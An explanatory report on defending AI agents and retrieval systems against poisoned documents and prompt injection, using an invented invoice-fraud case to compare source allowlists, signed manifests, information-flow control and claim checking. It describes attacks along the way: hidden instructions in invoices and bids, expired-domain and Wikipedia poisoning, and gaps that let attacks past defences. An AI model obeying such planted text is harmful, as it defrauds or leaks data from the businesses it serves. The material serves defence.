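AI tools that search the web have similar settings. According to the documentation for Anthropic's *web search tool*, a developer can list the only domains from which Anthropic's model, Claude, may receive results, or list domains to exclude. Developers should use only one of these lists, according to a 2026 version of the documentation. Some tools offer less choice. Posit, whose chatlas software connects programs to several companies' models, notes that allowed domains work with OpenAI and Claude, while blocked domains work with Claude and Google. A company using Google's search tool through chatlas therefore can't set a strict allowlist.

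Anthropic's tool includes subdomains automatically, so an entry for example.com also covers any address ending in .example.com. That is harmless if one firm runs the whole site, but unwise if the domain belongs to a hosting service that gives each customer a subdomain.

An approved site may also publish text from people whom nobody has approved. *AI Data Security* (2025), a paper that the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies from three other countries, cites an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia by editing pages just before the site takes one of its regular snapshots, which developers use to train models. To target a tool that reads live pages, an attacker would only need the false text to be there when the tool visits.

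The paper partly supports allowlisting. It advises organisations to use only authoritative sources where possible, but for data crawled from the web, it calls judgements about which domains to trust "ad-hoc and insufficient". It recommends relying on agreement between many websites instead, much as RA-RAG does. This advice mainly concerns training data from enormous numbers of pages, and a company that wants its agent to read customs tariffs from one government website has a much easier choice.

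### Manifests and signed documents

A company can avoid trusting a whole site or domain by approving individual documents and listing their cryptographic hashes in a manifest. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, and changing even one character produces a different fingerprint. When the legal department files the signed packaging contract, the software records the file's hash, then recalculates it before the AI system reads the file. If someone has changed the account number in between, the hashes won't match. The NSA paper recommends the same routine for datasets, where the publisher attaches a hash to each item and the user discards any item that fails the check.

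A matching hash is no evidence that the approved file was correct. If the legal department filed the contract with the wrong price, the file will still match. The hash also covers the file, not the text the model receives. An approved PDF with a hidden text layer, like those Liu and Ming tested, would match every time. To reduce this risk, the company could have someone review the extracted text before approval and hash that text too.

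An allowlist of file hashes works well for contracts, policies and price lists, which seldom change. It doesn't work for new invoices, because nobody can list a file's hash before the file exists.

Digital signatures let the furniture maker check that an invoice came from its supplier. The supplier signs each invoice with a private key, and the furniture maker checks the signature with the matching public key, which it keeps on its list of approved sources. The NSA paper advises whoever publishes a dataset to sign the original, and anyone who later revises it to sign the revision, so that users can accept genuine changes and reject others.

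DKIM does something like this for email, but a company's mail system usually signs whatever its users send, so a thief who gets into the clerk's mailbox can send messages with a valid signature. A supplier would make the fraud harder by keeping its invoice-signing key outside the mail system, although no signature can protect against a dishonest employee who is entitled to use the key.

The NSA paper also recommends content credentials, which are signed records of who made a file and how it was edited. It notes that they don't show whether the content is true.

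### Blocking or flagging

Some lists of trusted sources only produce warnings. llmshieldr, a package for the programming language R, scans retrieved passages before adding them to a model's prompt, according to its *RAG Pipeline* guide. A developer can give it a list of trusted sources. It reports a passage from any other source as a medium-severity finding but doesn't automatically block it.

The guide's example is slightly misleading because the passage that the package blocks comes from an unknown source but also contains an obvious malicious instruction, and only one of the six findings concerns its source. Findings about the source and about unusual text can together add at most 0.3 to a passage's risk score, while the blocked passage scored 1.0. A forged notice of new bank details, written in ordinary business language with no commands, might receive only the source finding. It would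 then presumably reach the model, leaving a warning in the log.

The package rightly runs its ordinary content rules on every passage, including those from trusted sources, while some mail filters make the mistake of exempting trusted senders.

A list that only flags documents from unapproved sources is a trust score with two values, and like any other score, it gives no protection unless staff check the flags. In the invented example, flagging everyone except established suppliers produces 300 flags a month, which staff could just about check. Flagging makes sense for low-risk uses such as summarising, where wrongly refusing a document does more harm than admitting a doubtful one, but the software should block unapproved sources when a document asks for a change of bank details.

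### Keeping the list accurate

A list gets less accurate every month unless someone maintains it. Employees add suppliers when they need to pay them, but have no comparable reason to remove them after the last order. Each entry should therefore have a named owner, preferably the person who deals with the supplier, and should expire on a set date unless the owner renews it. If the furniture maker lists 400 suppliers and reviews each one yearly, it has about eight to review a week, which takes two hours at fifteen minutes each.

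The entry should also record why the company approved the supplier. Microsoft's Restricted Content Discovery includes a small version of this. Administrators can let the people who run individual sites control the setting, but those people must give a reason when they change it, according to Microsoft's *SharePoint Advanced Management* (2026) notice.

Renewal should include checking who owns the domain. When a supplier closes or changes its name, it may let its old domain lapse, and anyone can then register it. The new owner can set up SPF, DKIM and DMARC correctly and pass every check as the old supplier. In ForcedLeak, a 2025 attack on Salesforce's AI agents, researchers used an expired domain that was still on an approved list. The NSA paper describes the same weakness in lists of web addresses used to build training datasets. Buying enough expired domains to poison such a dataset would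 often cost an attacker about $1,000, and in one case $60.

If public registration records show that the domain's current registration began after the company approved the supplier, the old registration probably lapsed and someone registered the domain again. The records are less useful when the owner sells a domain before it expires, because the original registration date usually remains. A telephone call to a known contact at the supplier works in both cases.

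Removing a supplier from the allowlist stops its new documents, but its old ones may still be in the RAG store. If the company removes a supplier because of fraud, it should remove or quarantine the old documents too, along with any summaries or other records the software made from them.

### A manifest tested on building regulations

In the master's thesis *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (2026), Yingyan He tested a manifest on a working system. The system used LightRAG, an open-source RAG system, to answer questions about UK building regulations from two official volumes. LightRAG retrieves passages of text, but it also has a language model read every document in advance and build a graph of things such as stairs and doors, with short descriptions of each one and of how they are related. The model that writes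 the answer receives both the passages and the descriptions.

The thesis used 150 questions, most of which asked for a specific value, such as the minimum width of an escape stair. Each question was run three times, and the attack had to succeed in at least two runs. A run counted as a success only if the system did not refuse to answer and its answer contained the attacker's value and none of the correct ones.

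With five planted passages per question, the text attack succeeded on 33 of the 150 questions, or 22%. This rate understates the damage, because about 60% of the answers lacked the correct value. Even a single planted passage was retrieved and cited every time. Adding more passages raised the planted share of cited references from about 22% to 42%, which made the attack succeed more often. A separate attack, on the graph, succeeded on 22 questions.

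The defences faced only the graph attack, with 72 questions poisoned and the other 78 left clean. One defence was a filter based on a manifest, which recorded the name, source and hash of each official file. It ranked each passage roughly as follows:

rank = similarity to the question + trust − signs of being an outlier

The formula also gives each part a weight. A passage from a listed file with a matching hash got a trust value of 2, and a passage from an unlisted file got −1. Only the 20 highest-ranked passages went to the model. The filter was a form of scoring, but the gap between the two trust values was so wide that it behaved like a block, and no planted passage reached the model.

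A second defence removed graph relations that contradicted a table of correct values. A third used another model to check each sentence of an answer against the cited evidence, and replaced the answer with a refusal if that model couldn't confirm every sentence.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Poisoned questions refused | Poisoned questions answered correctly | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
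| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% | 89.7% |
| Manifest filter | 2.3% | 0% | 85.6% | 92.3% |
| Graph check | 16.7% | 0% | 44.9% | 87.2% |
| Answer check | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| Manifest filter and answer check | 0% | 76.9% | 19.4% | 32.1% |

The manifest filter did best by a wide margin. Every combination that included the answer check refused 69% to 80% of poisoned questions and lost 58 to 74 points of clean accuracy. With all three defences on, no attack succeeded, but refusals count as failed attacks, and the system answered only about a sixth of the poisoned questions correctly.

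This is weak evidence against checking answers in general. LightRAG reports which files an answer cites but not which passages, so the checker compared each sentence with many unrelated passages and could rarely confirm anything. Every refusal in the main test came from a failure to confirm rather than a contradiction.

In a separate test with no poisoned documents, the manifest filter caused no measurable loss of accuracy, but the result was close. The test could rule out a loss of 5 points, the limit set in advance, but not one of 4.6. The manifest itself can't lower accuracy on a clean store, because every passage comes from a listed file and gets the same trust value, but the other parts of the formula can. One of them penalises passages found by only one search method, and when the thesis changed the graph search used in that comparison, clean accuracy fell by 32 points. A company that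 adopts a manifest should be wary of adding more sophisticated tests to it.

A follow-up experiment in the thesis used a genuine amendment to the fire safety guidance. The amendment was in the store but not on the manifest, so the filter should have hidden it. Yet the system answered 17 of 20 questions that depended on it, compared with 16 when the amendment was listed and 3 when it was absent altogether. For 14 of the 16 questions where the amendment had distinctive wording, that wording reached the model through the graph descriptions. None of it came through the retrieved passages.

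LightRAG had written those descriptions from the amendment when it built the graph. They did not identify their source document, so the filter could not remove them. False information got past the filter in the same way. In the few attacks that succeeded despite the filter, no planted passage appeared among the cited sources. Yingyan He concludes that a company should enforce the list before the system indexes a document. An ordinary RAG store has no graph, but a system that keeps summaries of its documents could have the same problem.

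The thesis also tested planted documents that had been rewritten to get past the defences. None of their passages reached the model while the manifest filter was on, which supports the argument that better wording can't get an unapproved source onto a list. But the attacker in these tests only added new files, and never altered a listed document or got one approved. The experiment is therefore good evidence about attacks from unapproved sources, but it didn't test attacks through compromised trusted parties. It also covered only one version of one RAG system, with one model writing the answers, and one person wrote the questions and analysed the results. The effects could easily be larger or smaller in other systems, although the leak through derived text seems likely to occur wherever software discards the record of a document's origin.

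### New suppliers and genuine amendments

Allowlists can keep out documents the company needs, such as a new supplier's first invoice from an unlisted domain. A list of approved hashes would block a genuine new amendment to the building regulations as well as a forged one, because nobody has approved either hash. But a forged amendment can be very effective if it gets in. In three of the thesis's test cases without any defence, all 18 answers repeated the false value from a planted notice of a 2026 amendment as current. Many also gave the correct value but described it as superseded.

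Advocates of lists reply that a refused document should go to a person who can admit it. The thesis recommends adding documents, including official amendments, through an authenticated, logged process and treating the right to add them as a privileged role. To add an amendment, an employee would download it from the government's website instead of accepting an emailed copy, confirm that it is the current edition, and add its hash to the manifest.

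For a new supplier, the employee would look up the firm in the company register and call a number she found independently, not the one on the invoice. Microsoft's Payables Agent puts a block on new vendors, which is a simple version of this step.

Admission should also record when a document takes effect. The thesis tested a system with questions about amendments that were 18 days from coming into force. When the amendments were in the store, the system presented a future rule as current in one of five answers. Every document was genuine, so a manifest with no dates would not have prevented the error.

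The supervised route answers most of the objection, but it takes time. If each of the 100 monthly documents from unrecognised senders needs fifteen minutes of checking, that is 25 hours of work a month, and honest suppliers wait longer to be paid. A busy employee may also start approving everything, and then the list no longer keeps anyone out. The company can limit this risk by having someone other than the person who wants the supplier approve it.

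An allowlist works less well for bids. The furniture maker invites bids partly to hear from packaging firms it doesn't know, so it can't refuse strangers. It could make bidders register first, but a firm that wants to hide text in its bid can register under its real name. The furniture maker would then know who sent the bid, but its AI system would still have to read it.

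## The case for trusting no outside document

Scores and lists both give approved senders easier treatment, and a thief who takes over an approved supplier's mailbox gets that treatment too. Some security specialists would avoid this by trusting no outside document, whoever sent it.

Any sender can be compromised, and models can't reliably separate instructions from data. Proponents of trusting no outside document therefore assume that some malicious documents will reach the model and that it will sometimes follow the instructions in them, so they limit what an agent can do when that happens. David C recommends relying mainly on safeguards that contain no language model.

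He suggests assuming that an attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use, and asking what the worst outcome would be. For the furniture maker, that's a false draft if the agent can only draft invoices, but theft if it can change bank details and release payments. He says that if a company can't tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not suit a language model.

David C also recommends a simple rule from an online discussion between the software developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from a party, the model's privileges should drop to that party's. The packaging supplier may submit an invoice or ask when it will be paid, but it may not edit the furniture maker's supplier records, so an agent reading the supplier's email shouldn't be able to edit them either. A thief using the supplier's mailbox then gains only the supplier's privileges,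 and the furniture maker doesn't have to judge whether the supplier is honest or its password is safe.

The agent's login does not replace such limits. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is authorised to do there.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can plant an instruction in the content that makes such an agent send them the data. Willison distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of these attacks, because in web security 95% is "very much a failing grade". He advises users who combine tools from different makers to avoid giving an agent all three capabilities.

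Suppose the furniture maker's agent can read bids, search earlier ones and email bidders. A bidder could hide a request in its bid for the agent to send it competitors' prices. The company could prevent the leak by having a clerk read every reply before sending it.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends this idea to other kinds of harm. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of the following properties in any one session:

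- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state (for example, by editing a record) or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not run without supervision, such as a person approving its actions.

The trifecta and Meta's rule differ for an agent that can pay invoices but can't send messages. A fraudster could use it to steal £18,400 without any data leaving the company. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) acknowledges that the trifecta covers only data theft and praises Meta for including changes of state in its rule.

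| Rule | What it restricts | Effect on an agent that reads and pays invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal trifecta | Combinations of tools that allow data theft | None, if the agent can't send anything out |
| Rule of Two | Agents with all three properties and no supervision | A person or another reliable check must approve its payments |
| Privileges drop to the sender's | Any tool the sender would not be allowed to use | It can't pay while it is reading a supplier's text |

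In a later addition to *New prompt injection papers*, Willison objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrustworthy inputs and changes of state as safe. An agent with no private data could still do damage, such as by ordering 10,000 unwanted boxes through a public website. But Meta describes its rule as a supplement to ordinary principles such as giving each system the fewest privileges it needs. It also warns that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail if a user blindly confirms a warning.

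### How often models obey planted instructions

The case for these limits would be weaker if models now almost never obeyed planted instructions. *The Same Zero* (October 2026) reports a test of the model DeepSeek-chat on the banking suite of AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent carries out office tasks while attackers plant instructions in the data it reads. The test ran each of the 576 combinations of 16 user tasks, nine attacker goals and four standard types of attack once. With no defence, the attacks succeeded in 4.3% of cases, with an uncertainty range of 3.0% to 6.3%.

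Earlier tests of other models found much higher rates. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) reports 48 successful attacks on GPT-4o in the banking suite. That is a third of the cases, if the suite had the same 16 tasks and nine goals. The paper used a particularly strong attack, in which the attacker knows which tools the agent has. The DeepSeek test did not include this attack, so the gap between 33% and 4.3% may be due to differences in the attacks as much as in the models.

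Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, tested four older OpenAI models on simulated websites. Planted text diverted the undefended agents from their tasks in 15% to 29% of cases on a copy of GitLab, a site for software projects, and in 36% to 61% on a copy of Reddit. These figures include cases where the agent was diverted but did not achieve the attacker's goal.

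All three tests used attacks written in advance. Willison describes a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues in which attackers could revise their attempts against 12 published defences. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of these defences, but the attackers got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time. One automated method had 32 sessions of five rounds each and could see the system's output. A group of 500 people competing for $20,000 defeated every defence.

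A fraudster emailing invoices usually can't see how the agent responds, so he would find this harder. But he can send more than one invoice. If each attempt had an independent 4.3% chance of success, 16 attempts would give him about an even chance of at least one success, whether he sent them all to one company or one each to 16. Attempts on the same system are probably not independent, so this is only a rough guide. David C advises companies to log failed tool calls because an attacker will probably have to refine his attack, and the failures may reveal him early.

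### How information-flow control works

If the model will sometimes follow instructions in a document, the company needs a check that those instructions can't override. One candidate is information-flow control, which labels data by origin and blocks actions influenced by data with the wrong label. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, traces the underlying theory to work from 1976. Two designs from 2025, CaMeL from Google DeepMind and FIDES from Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, apply information-flow control to AI agents. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) calls CaMeL the exception to the "alarmingly little progress" he had seen on prompt injection in two and a half years.

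In FIDES, software wrapped around each tool labels data as the tool reads it. The simplest labels are "trusted" and "untrusted". Each field can have its own label, so the time a server received an email could be marked trusted even if the body is untrusted.

Anything the system derives from labelled data inherits the least trusted label among its inputs. If z comes from x and y, then:

label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y), where T ⊔ U = U

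Software can't tell exactly which words influenced a model's output, so FIDES joins (⊔) the labels of everything the model read. A summary of twenty internal price lists and one outsider's email is therefore labeled untrusted.

Labels can also list people. One kind lists everyone who could have written the data, and joining two labels combines their lists. Another lists everyone allowed to read the data, and joining two labels keeps only the people on both lists. If finance and sales may read a price list, and finance and legal may read a contract, only finance may read a summary of the two.

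Before a tool runs, ordinary software checks the labels against that tool's policy. A payment tool might require that the decision to pay came from a trusted context and that the account number is trusted. An email tool might require that every recipient is allowed to read the contents. If a call fails the check, the system blocks it or asks a person.

Under these rules, a simple agent can't use any important tool once it has read a single invoice, because everything it decides afterwards is untrusted. CaMeL and FIDES avoid this by using two models, an arrangement that Willison proposed in 2023. A planner chooses the tools but sees only a placeholder for each untrusted text, which a quarantined model reads without access to any tools. In CaMeL, according to TechSpot, the planner writes its plan in a stripped-down version of Python, and the software that runs the plan traces where each piece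 of data came from.

CaMeL's plan can't depend on what the tools return, so the next step can't depend on the document. FIDES allows this by letting the planner open a placeholder and read the text, but it then treats the planner's later decisions as untrusted.

FIDES can also limit the quarantined model's answer to a fixed type, such as yes or no, a choice from a list, or a number. Costa and colleagues argue that such short answers have little room for a malicious instruction, so a policy may let some of them influence important actions. They left this feature out of their main benchmark tests because few tasks needed it.

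### The £18,400 invoice with labels

Suppose a clerk tells the furniture maker's agent to process the day's invoices. The packaging invoice contains a new account number and hidden text telling the model to pay immediately. A system built on these principles could handle it as follows:

1. The email tool fetches the invoice, labels its text untrusted and stores it behind a placeholder. The planner sees only that an invoice has arrived.
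2. The planner asks the quarantined model for an amount, a date, an account number and the supplier's name, which the model must choose from the company's 400 approved suppliers. The hidden text may fool this model, but without tools the worst it can do is return wrong values.
3. The software labels all these values untrusted because they came from the invoice.
4. The software looks up the supplier's stored account number. Under strict inheritance this number is untrusted too, because an untrusted name determined which record the software opened. The company therefore makes an exception for names chosen from the approved list, since they can lead only to accounts it has already confirmed.
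5. The payment tool accepts only a trusted account number. The stored number passes, but the number on the invoice does not. Since the two differ, the software holds the payment and asks an employee to call the supplier on the number already on file.
6. The amount is also untrusted, so a person approves it or the software compares it with a purchase order.

If a business trusts no outside document, it handles an invoice the same way whether a stranger sent it or a thief sent it from the supplier's email account. Under the constructed score from earlier, the thief's documents got 0.915 and went through automatically.

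The check on the account number in step 5 is essential. In their benchmark tests, Costa and colleagues used policies that checked whether the decision to call a tool was trusted but did not check the values passed to the tool. Under such a policy, the planner could decide to pay the invoice because the clerk asked it to, and then pass the thief's account number to the payment tool without reading it.

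Confirming new account numbers by phone need not take long. If 12 of the 1,000 monthly documents ask for a change of bank details and each call takes fifteen minutes, the calls take three hours a month. Inspecting 300 documents from new and unrecognised senders takes 30 hours. The calls protect against only one kind of fraud, but it is a costly kind, and they do so for every sender.

### The cost in completed tasks

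Blocking an agent whenever untrusted text has influenced it also stops some legitimate work. Costa and colleagues measured this on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and no attacks, and their comparison included a basic agent in which one model reads everything.

| Agent | Workspace tasks | Travel tasks | Banking tasks | Slack tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
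| Basic, with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

In return, the policy checks stopped every attack. Without them, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic agent and 21 against FIDES.

The drop in banking, from 98.8% to 52.5%, matters most for invoices. Many banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for instance to schedule a transaction. The policy blocked these tasks on purpose, because attacks also rely on the agent following instructions in a file. The furniture maker could avoid some of this loss by deciding in advance what the agent does with every invoice, so the document only supplies values. Requiring trusted account numbers as well would presumably block more tasks than these figures show.

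Two papers on rival designs report low completion rates for CaMeL. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. That test ran CaMeL's released code through an adapter, which may have put it at a disadvantage. In *Kairos* (2026), with one of the agent models tested, attacks on CaMeL succeeded 0.4% of the time on average, and CaMeL completed 37% of tasks while under attack. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, also reports a substantial drop in completed tasks.

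These designs can also cost more to run. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL and FIDES to agents that operate a computer screen. The version based on CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) as an undefended agent. The version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many because it sent the full history to the planner at every step.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparison is unfair to information-flow control. The undefended agent gets credit for every task it completes, although in practice companies often make a person approve each important action. They therefore counted approvals as well. They also built PRUDENTIA, a successor to FIDES whose planner knows the labels and policies and tries to avoid steps that would need approval. The results with GPT-5 on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, averaged over five runs, were:

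| Agent | Tasks completed with approvals | Approvals needed | Tasks completed without approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, a person approves every important action | 72.3% | 52.0 | 35.1% |
| Basic, with labels | 72.3% | 40.4 | 43.4% |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 41.3 | 57.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | 80.0% | 7.3 | 72.7% |

PRUDENTIA completed slightly more tasks than FIDES with less than a fifth of the approvals. This comparison seems more useful for a company that would never let an agent pay invoices unsupervised. Fewer approval requests should also help employees take each one seriously.

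The count is based on the assumption that the person approves every action needed for a completed task, which is reasonable when nobody is attacking. It does not measure whether a busy clerk would refuse a bad request. Kolluri and colleagues also warn that an attacker might manipulate the information shown in an approval request, and they leave the design of approval screens to future work.

### Who decides what counts as trusted

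The guarantees depend on somebody choosing the correct labels. Costa and colleagues labelled a field untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's planted attacks used it. That gives a clear baseline for an experiment, but a company doesn't know which fields an attacker will use.

In one of their banking tasks, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent judged a large amount suspicious and changed the password without reading the transaction's untrusted subject line. The policy allowed this because the amount was labeled trusted. But the sender of a payment can presumably choose the amount, so an outsider might have been able to trigger the password change.

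Some of the proposals reintroduce source ranking. One of Meta's examples satisfies the Rule of Two by letting an email agent read only messages from "trustworthy senders, such as close friends". Another uses records of authorship to filter what a programming agent reads. Both are allowlists, and a message from a friend's stolen account would pass the first. Costa and colleagues mention that a company could trust a sender's address after a DMARC check, but an attacker who had broken into the supplier's mailbox would pass that check too.

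PRUDENTIA brings back a similar decision by letting a person "endorse" an untrusted text, which relabels it as trusted. The planner can then read it and act on it freely. In an example from Kolluri and colleagues, an email lists ten jobs that would each normally need approval, and one endorsement covers them all. That saves nine interruptions, but a clerk deciding whether to endorse an email will probably look first at who sent it. If she endorses such an email from a thief using a supplier's account, all ten jobs go ahead.

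Supporters of the strict position would reply that a company can label everything from outside as untrusted and never rank one supplier above another. This works fairly well for new invoices but less well for the company's own records, because many of them came from outside. A supplier's stored account number, for instance, probably came from a form that the supplier filled in. If such numbers stayed untrusted, the agent could never pay anyone, so an employee eventually has to confirm each number and relabel it.

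Even so, the employee who makes that call decides about one account number for one purpose, whereas putting the supplier on an allowlist or giving it a high score means judging every document it will send from then on. So the strict position still involves ranking sources, but the company can limit this to a few facts it has checked.

Labeling each text with its possible writers could also limit what the agent can do with it. The agent would keep only the privileges that all those writers share, in line with the rule that David C recommends. It might update the packaging supplier's delivery date based on an invoice that only the supplier could have written, but it could change nothing based on a text that mixes the invoice with a public web page. The company would still need to know who wrote each document, but not whether they were honest.

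The list of protected fields also has to be complete. *The Same Zero* describes a defence that checked tool fields with names such as "recipient", "to" and "account". The fields in AgentDojo's email tool are named "recipients", "cc" and "bcc", so the check did not cover them. The defence cut the attack success rate from 4.3% to 0.5%, and the three attacks that still succeeded all changed a password. A furniture maker could make a similar mistake by protecting "account number" but forgetting "IBAN", the international form of the same number.

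CaMeL, FIDES and PRUDENTIA all assume that the user, the planner and the tools are trustworthy. If a thief takes over the account of the furniture maker's clerk, the system treats the thief's requests as trusted instructions. The labels also have to stay attached to the data through storage and retrieval, which many document pipelines don't ensure.

### Believing a false document

A system that never follows instructions in a document can still accept false information from it. If an invoice lists £81,400 instead of £18,400, the quarantined model will return £81,400, and the label will show only that the number came from outside. Meta says its rule does not cover misinformation in an agent's answers.

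With policy checks on, AgentDojo recorded 14 successful attacks against the strictest version of FIDES, whose planner never sees untrusted text. Costa and colleagues reclassified all 14 as failed attacks, partly because some only altered text without changing the agent's actions or leaking anything. That reasoning is fair in a test of whether attackers can control an agent, but an altered summary could still lead a manager to pick the wrong supplier.

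Limiting the quarantined model to short answers doesn't remove the problem either. Costa and colleagues seem right that a yes or no is unlikely to carry an instruction, but if the question is whether an invoice matches the delivery, a fraudster needs only a false yes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* reports a similar weakness in agents that look at screens. Extra models that checked what the agent saw had trouble telling fake cookie banners from real ones, and they missed an attack that altered the page's pixels.

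The company can check an amount or account number against a record that the sender could not have changed. A bid's score is harder to check. If hidden text causes the quarantined model to score a bid at 95 out of 100, the answer still has the correct type and an untrusted label, but the company has no record of the correct score to compare it with. The company could instead use the model only to extract prices and delivery dates, calculate the ranking in ordinary software, and have a person read the rest of the bid.

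## The case for checking claims instead of senders

Limiting what an agent can do doesn't stop it from accepting a false invoice as true, so advocates of checking claims would look for evidence about each important statement in a document, whoever sent it. Even a supplier that has sent forty correct invoices can send a wrong one, and an invoice from a firm that nobody at the company has heard of may be correct.

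The best argument for checking claims is that a sender's record is only indirect evidence about any particular invoice. If the furniture maker wants to know whether it owes £18,400, the purchase order its own staff wrote last month is much better evidence than the supplier's past accuracy. Also, a thief who breaks into the supplier's mailbox benefits from the supplier's good record, but he can't edit the furniture maker's files.

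Nobody can check everything in a document, and most of it doesn't matter much. A packaging invoice may contain thirty facts, but an error in the amount or the account number costs far more than one in the box dimensions.

### Grading the source and the claim separately

Military intelligence officers have long graded a source and its report separately, using a letter for the source and a number for the information. The British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed a system for this during the Second World War, and NATO still uses a version of it, as Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) describe.

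| Source | Meaning | Information | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtfully true |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

The letter depends mainly on how often the source has been right before, like the history input in the constructed score. The number depends on how well the claim fits other evidence. If the established packaging supplier sends an invoice with a new account number, that account number might get A5, because the supplier's record is excellent but the claim contradicts what is on file. The amount on a new supplier's first invoice might get F1 if it matches a purchase order and a delivery record. Under the constructed score, the packaging supplier's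 invoice would go through automatically and the new supplier's would wait. An A5 is a good reason to check the claim, though it doesn't prove fraud, since a genuine change of bank would get the same grade.

People find it hard to grade a source's reliability separately from a report's accuracy. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, describes a 1968 study of a US Army field exercise in which nearly nine in ten ratings paired matching grades, such as A1 or C3. About three-quarters of the ratings were B2. Samet then tested 37 Army captains and found that only about a quarter treated the two scales as independent. Some matching is reasonable, because reliable sources tend to send true reports. But the grades can't help anyone decide what to check if officers give B2 to nearly everything.

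The captains relied more on a report's information grade than on its source grade when estimating whether it was true, but they differed widely in the probability they attached to the same grade. Samet suggested replacing both scales with one estimate of the probability that a report is true, based on all the available evidence. This would bring back a single score, but each report would have its own.

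Kelly and colleagues asked 74 intelligence analysts to rate information described only by two grades, one for the source and one for the claim. When judging how trustworthy the information was, the analysts preferred a good source with a doubtful claim to a poor source with a credible one in all three pairings tested. This preference disappeared when they judged how likely the information was to be accurate, and in the most extreme pairing they rated the poor source with the credible claim (E1) above the good source with the doubtful one (A5). A group of 175 people from outside intelligence work also gave the source more weight when judging trustworthiness, though less consistently.

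This could matter for the wording of an approval screen. A clerk asked whether she trusts an invoice will probably think about the sender, while one asked whether the account number is correct may look for evidence that it is. The participants saw only grades and no reports, so the effect could be different in a real office.

### An insider with a valid key

*RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) applies claim checking to AI systems that answer the public's questions about taxes and benefits. The attacker in the paper is an insider who changes one number in an official document.

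Suppose a system accepts any document signed with an approved key and checks nothing else. An insider who holds such a key can take a genuine document, change a number, and sign the result. The system admits the document because the signature is valid. Patil concludes that a signature check gives no protection against this insider, whose attacks succeed as often as they would with no defence.

The argument seems right, and it applies equally to a thief with a stolen key and to a manifest if the insider can add hashes to it. Signatures still keep out anyone without a key, so RAGShield checks them first and then checks the numbers.

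Some other defences look for planted passages by comparing embeddings, the vectors that a RAG system uses to find passages with similar meanings. Patil argues that these can't detect a changed number. A common way to make a passage's vector is to average the vectors of its tokens. If the passage has n tokens and the number takes up t of them, then:

shift in the passage's vector ≤ (t / n) × B

B is the most that any one token's vector changes. In a passage of 200 tokens where the number takes up two, the shift is at most 1% of B, and the formula doesn't include the size of the change in dollars. The derivation is too simple for modern embedding models, in which changing one token slightly alters the vectors of the others, but the measurements support its conclusion. Changing a deduction from $15,000 to $15,500 gave a similarity of 0.9997, and changing it to $65,000 gave 0.9998, where 1 means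 that two vectors point the same way.

### Checking a changed tax deduction

The main example in Patil's paper is a document that gives the standard tax deduction for a single person as $15,500, when the correct figure is $15,000. RAGShield handles it as follows:

1. The software uses fixed text patterns to find the amount and the words that say what it refers to. It records the claim as "standard deduction, single filer, 15,500, US dollars".
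2. It looks up the same item in a registry of claims taken from other documents. Three sources give $15,000.
3. It calculates the share of those sources that agree with the new figure, which is 0/3, or 0. A share above 0.8 would make the claim verified, and a share of 0 makes it suspicious. The software treats anything in between as disputed.
4. It blocks the passage and gives the model one containing $15,000 instead.

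The software separately checks when the figure changed. The US Internal Revenue Service usually announces new amounts in October or November, and they take effect on 1 January. The software flags a change that arrives at any other time, so an insider who altered the deduction in June would trigger this check as well, but one who waited until November would not.

Genuine changes are harder to handle. When the IRS raises the deduction, the first document with the new figure also disagrees with the three older ones, so the software would presumably flag it until someone updated the registry. A law that changed the deduction mid-year would set off the date check too. Someone therefore has to keep the registry and the calendar accurate, much as someone has to maintain an allowlist.

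### What the 430 attacks tested

Patil built a registry from 2,742 passages in five IRS publications and chose 86 claims to attack. The attacks altered each claim in five ways, raising its figure by $1, $100, $500 or $1,000, or cutting it by about 3% to imitate an earlier year's figure. None of these 430 attacks succeeded, while a defence that used only embeddings missed 81.6% of them.

According to the paper's summary, embedding-based defences missed 79% to 90% of the same attacks, but this range comes from a separate test of 100 attacks on a partly artificial collection. RAGShield stopped all 100 of those too. For that test, Patil rebuilt three of the four comparison defences from published descriptions, so the originals might have done better.

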